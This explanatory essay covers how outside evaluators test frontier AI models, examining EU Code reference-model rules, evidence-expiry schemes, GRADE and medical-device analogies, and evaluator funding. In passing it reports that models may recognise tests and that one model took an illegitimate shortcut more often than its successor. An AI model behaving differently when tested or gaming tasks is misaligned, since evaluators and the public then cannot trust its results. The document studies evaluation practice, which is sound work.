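| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Models with significantly greater abilities |
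| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. This is their own interpretation, not the Commission's. Their access levels don't correspond to the assurance levels. An AAL-1 auditor can see logits, the raw scores behind a model's choice of each word, while Charnock and colleagues count the closely related log-probabilities as grey-box access. An evaluator who reports "level 1 access" should say which scheme they are using.

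A more serious problem is that someone has to know how much a model's abilities have grown before deciding how much access outside evaluators need to measure them. Usually only the developer knows. If the developer's own tests missed a large jump, outsiders would get the shallow access meant for a minor update and might miss the jump too. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving evaluators deeper access to a random selection of supposedly minor updates.

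Industry guidance has the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from a group of leading AI companies, divides outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, outsiders rerun the developer's tests, review its methods or check its reasoning. In robustness assessments, they apply their own methods. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

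If outsiders only confirm a developer's results, the evidence is still a developer report, though a checked one. Outsiders who rerun a test can find scoring errors, but if the test measures knowledge of textbook biology instead of the ability to make a weapon, rerunning it will give the same misleading result. Reviewing the method could expose that flaw, but not a bug that appears only when someone runs the test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and their own tests usually determine how far a model seems from the threshold.

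OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more useful on how to run a test once an evaluator has access. It recommends choosing the setup according to the claim being tested. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should use the strongest credible setup. Those comparing models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. Those testing safeguards should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary would have the resources to carry out.

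In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also recommends considering the cost of each success. If an attack works once in 20 tries and each try costs $100, an attacker can expect to succeed for about $2,000, even though the attack may look unreliable.

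OpenAI has an interest in these recommendations because it asks evaluators to run at least one baseline on its models through its own Codex software. The request is reasonable because customers use Codex. More importantly, the guidance does not settle how to test for misalignment and other tendencies, even though a model's ability to recognise tests matters most for claims about them.

### When an earlier model can stand in for a new one

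Developers release many variants, and testing each one from scratch would waste effort if a close relative has already passed. Under the EU Code, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
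- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". To qualify, it must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with the AI Office having received a report on it. The developer must also know the earlier model well and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

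This rule makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have tested. If the larger model couldn't help someone make a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. The rule works less well for tendencies, because a less capable model can behave worse. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 took the illegitimate shortcut more often than its successor. The condition about known differences should cover such cases, but a developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences.

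The benchmark condition also depends on what counts as a negligible margin. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. With no margin, the new model would meet the condition on all ten only about 0.1% of the time. A margin of two standard errors raises that to 79%, but 18% of models that are actually one standard error better on every benchmark would also pass. A signatory should set the margin before it sees the scores.

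The United States has cleared medical devices by a similar argument since 1976. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety. Devices already on sale in 1976 could serve as predicates without a modern review, much as models released before July 2025 can serve as references in the EU.

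Small differences can add up along a chain of such comparisons. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of preserving safety, the whole chain has about a 60% chance. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced an artificial hip made by DePuy back through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. The hip reached the market without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after patient data showed that unusually many people needed a replacement within five years.

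The EU Code limits such chains by requiring a full assessment of each newer reference model. It is less clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation because it was "similarly safe" counts as fully assessed, and so can serve as a reference for later models. The AI Office could settle this by accepting only reference models that outside evaluators have tested.

Far more devices are cleared by equivalence than go through the stricter approval process, so recall counts alone can mislead. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared by equivalence, while 21 involved devices approved through the stricter process. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* (Dubin and colleagues, 2021)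 found that devices approved through the stricter process were more likely to be recalled, probably because that process handles the riskiest devices. Neither comparison shows how safe the same device would have been under the other route.

The choice of predicate seems to matter more. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had the most serious type of recall were about 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves. Evaluators of AI models should therefore check what happened to the reference model after its release, including incidents discovered after the comparison.

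An engineer can compare the shape and materials of two hip implants and identify what changed, but comparing two sets of model weights reveals very little about behaviour. Equivalence is easier to test in AI models, however, because a developer can run both models on the same 10,000 tasks in an afternoon, while a hip maker can't repeat an operation on the same patient with a different implant. The hospital should therefore replay its old test calls to each new version of the agent and look for calls whose results changed.

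### When evidence expires

An assessment can become outdated even if nobody modifies the model. Under the EU Code, signatories must update their report when they have reason to think that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues list possible grounds, including a change in the model's abilities, tools or use, and serious incidents involving a similar model. A better testing method can also be a reason to update. If evaluators learn how to get twice the performance from the same model, last year's score may no longer be a safe estimate of what it can do.

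A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless that model hasn't changed, counts as similarly safe for every identified risk, or will be replaced by a more capable one within a month.

Brundage and colleagues propose scheduling audits according to how fast each thing being audited changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture periodically, major releases and incidents as they happen, and filters and settings continuously. Findings would automatically become invalid when a key assumption failed.

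The most detailed rules come from *R-BED*, the evaluation framework that ties evidence to a configuration. Each piece of evidence has a review date, sometimes a fixed expiry date, and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the default effect depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relied on that component:

| Evidence's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
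|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing permission only until a deadline, and can't support giving the system more authority. If the scheduling agent's record on difficult callers depends critically on the model, a major model update would invalidate that record.

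If the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim becomes unresolved again. Permission to operate can't outlast the fixed expiry date of any evidence it depends on. Evidence with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so an evaluator can't keep it valid by not listing its dependencies.

The rules are harder to apply to a learned system than the table suggests, because somebody has to decide whether an update is minor or major. A vendor that retrains a model with only a few added examples may call the result a patch. *R-BED* also has no rule for many patches in a row. If each of 50 patches had a 1% chance of breaking some behaviour, the chance that at least one did would be 39%. A hospital could add its own rule, such as replaying a fixed set of calls after every update, whatever the vendor calls it. *R-BED* acknowledges that nobody has shown that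 its rules improve decisions.

| Scheme | Developer's word | Independent testing | Earlier model as a stand-in | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Much at AAL-1, very little at AAL-4 | At every level | Auditors state why one system represents another | When a key assumption fails |
| EU Code | A detailed report to the AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions | If "similarly safe or safer" | After material changes; six-month updates for top models |
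| *R-BED* | Not enough alone where harm could be serious | By a separate team, which may be internal | Only where the evidence still applies | By date and by change |
| US device equivalence | The manufacturer's comparison | Often no new clinical trial | If "substantially equivalent" | No fixed date; significant changes need a new clearance |

### Ranking evidence and then adjusting it

None of these schemes gives evaluators a way to rate the evidence as a whole. Medicine has one, called GRADE (Guyatt and colleagues, 2008). Reviewers initially rate evidence from randomised trials as high quality and evidence from observational studies, in which doctors record what happened without assigning treatments, as low. They then move the rating up or down to reach a final rating of high, moderate, low or very low.

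They can lower the rating for five kinds of flaw, each of which has a close counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Flaw | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The model recognises the test |
| Inconsistency | The hospital's test and the vendor's report disagree |
| Indirectness | The record comes from another task or version |
| Imprecision | The test has only 50 calls |
| Publication bias | The developer published the best of many results |

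Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses produce larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. The last reason applies well to reports that go against the developer's own interests, such as Anthropic's admission about its filters.

The starting ranking for medical evidence is harder to apply to AI systems. Randomisation protects a trial against the risk that patients who get a treatment may differ from those who don't. A direct test of a model has no comparable protection against the model behaving differently because it is being tested. The best source also varies with the claim, so no single starting ranking would suit every evaluation.

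Even in medicine, GRADE ratings predict less than users might hope. *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (Gartlehner and colleagues, 2016) tested whether highly rated results were more likely to hold up as new studies came in. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.58. GRADE is still useful because reviewers have to write down their reasons, as the hospital should for its discount factors. But AI evaluators who adopt it shouldn't treat a "high" rating as a probability that a result will hold up.

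### Objections to the schemes

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They argue that automation may reduce the cost and that a lower level is adequate where mistakes would do less harm. A single hospital could hardly pay for even an AAL-1 audit, but 100 hospitals could share one for $3,000 to $6,000 each. Each hospital would still have to test its own booking rules and software, because a shared audit can't cover every local setup.

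Companies also worry that evaluators will expose their secrets. An evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and one who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts can probably keep these risks manageable. Some more ambitious technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a secure environment that protects both the model and the test, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

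Secrecy also leaves the public with less information, as it did with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, but patients and most buyers would still see only the summary.

A third danger is that evaluators satisfy the rules without finding out whether the system is safe. *R-BED* acknowledges that a record could follow every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures, keeping audit criteria hard to game, and having a separate body audit the auditors. That body could also plant known faults in practice systems, as researchers do in auditing games, and build a track record of how many each auditor finds.

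The hardest objection is about who pays the evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership that puts evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture inside the company. NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. An evaluator can do honest work under such an arrangement, but readers have good reason to ask how much the other contract is worth. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have varied sources of income and a waiting period before they move between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditors.

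Changing who pays evaluators would not remove all the pressure on them. METR takes no fees for its evaluations but still needs companies to give it access. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A legal right of access would address METR's problem more directly than a new source of funding.

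The EU's AI Office already has the power to evaluate models itself, but few people to do it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the Office's safety unit. They expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 developers. Even so, 36 people can't spend months inside each one, so the Office will have to choose a few claims to test and rely on developers and outside evaluators for the rest.
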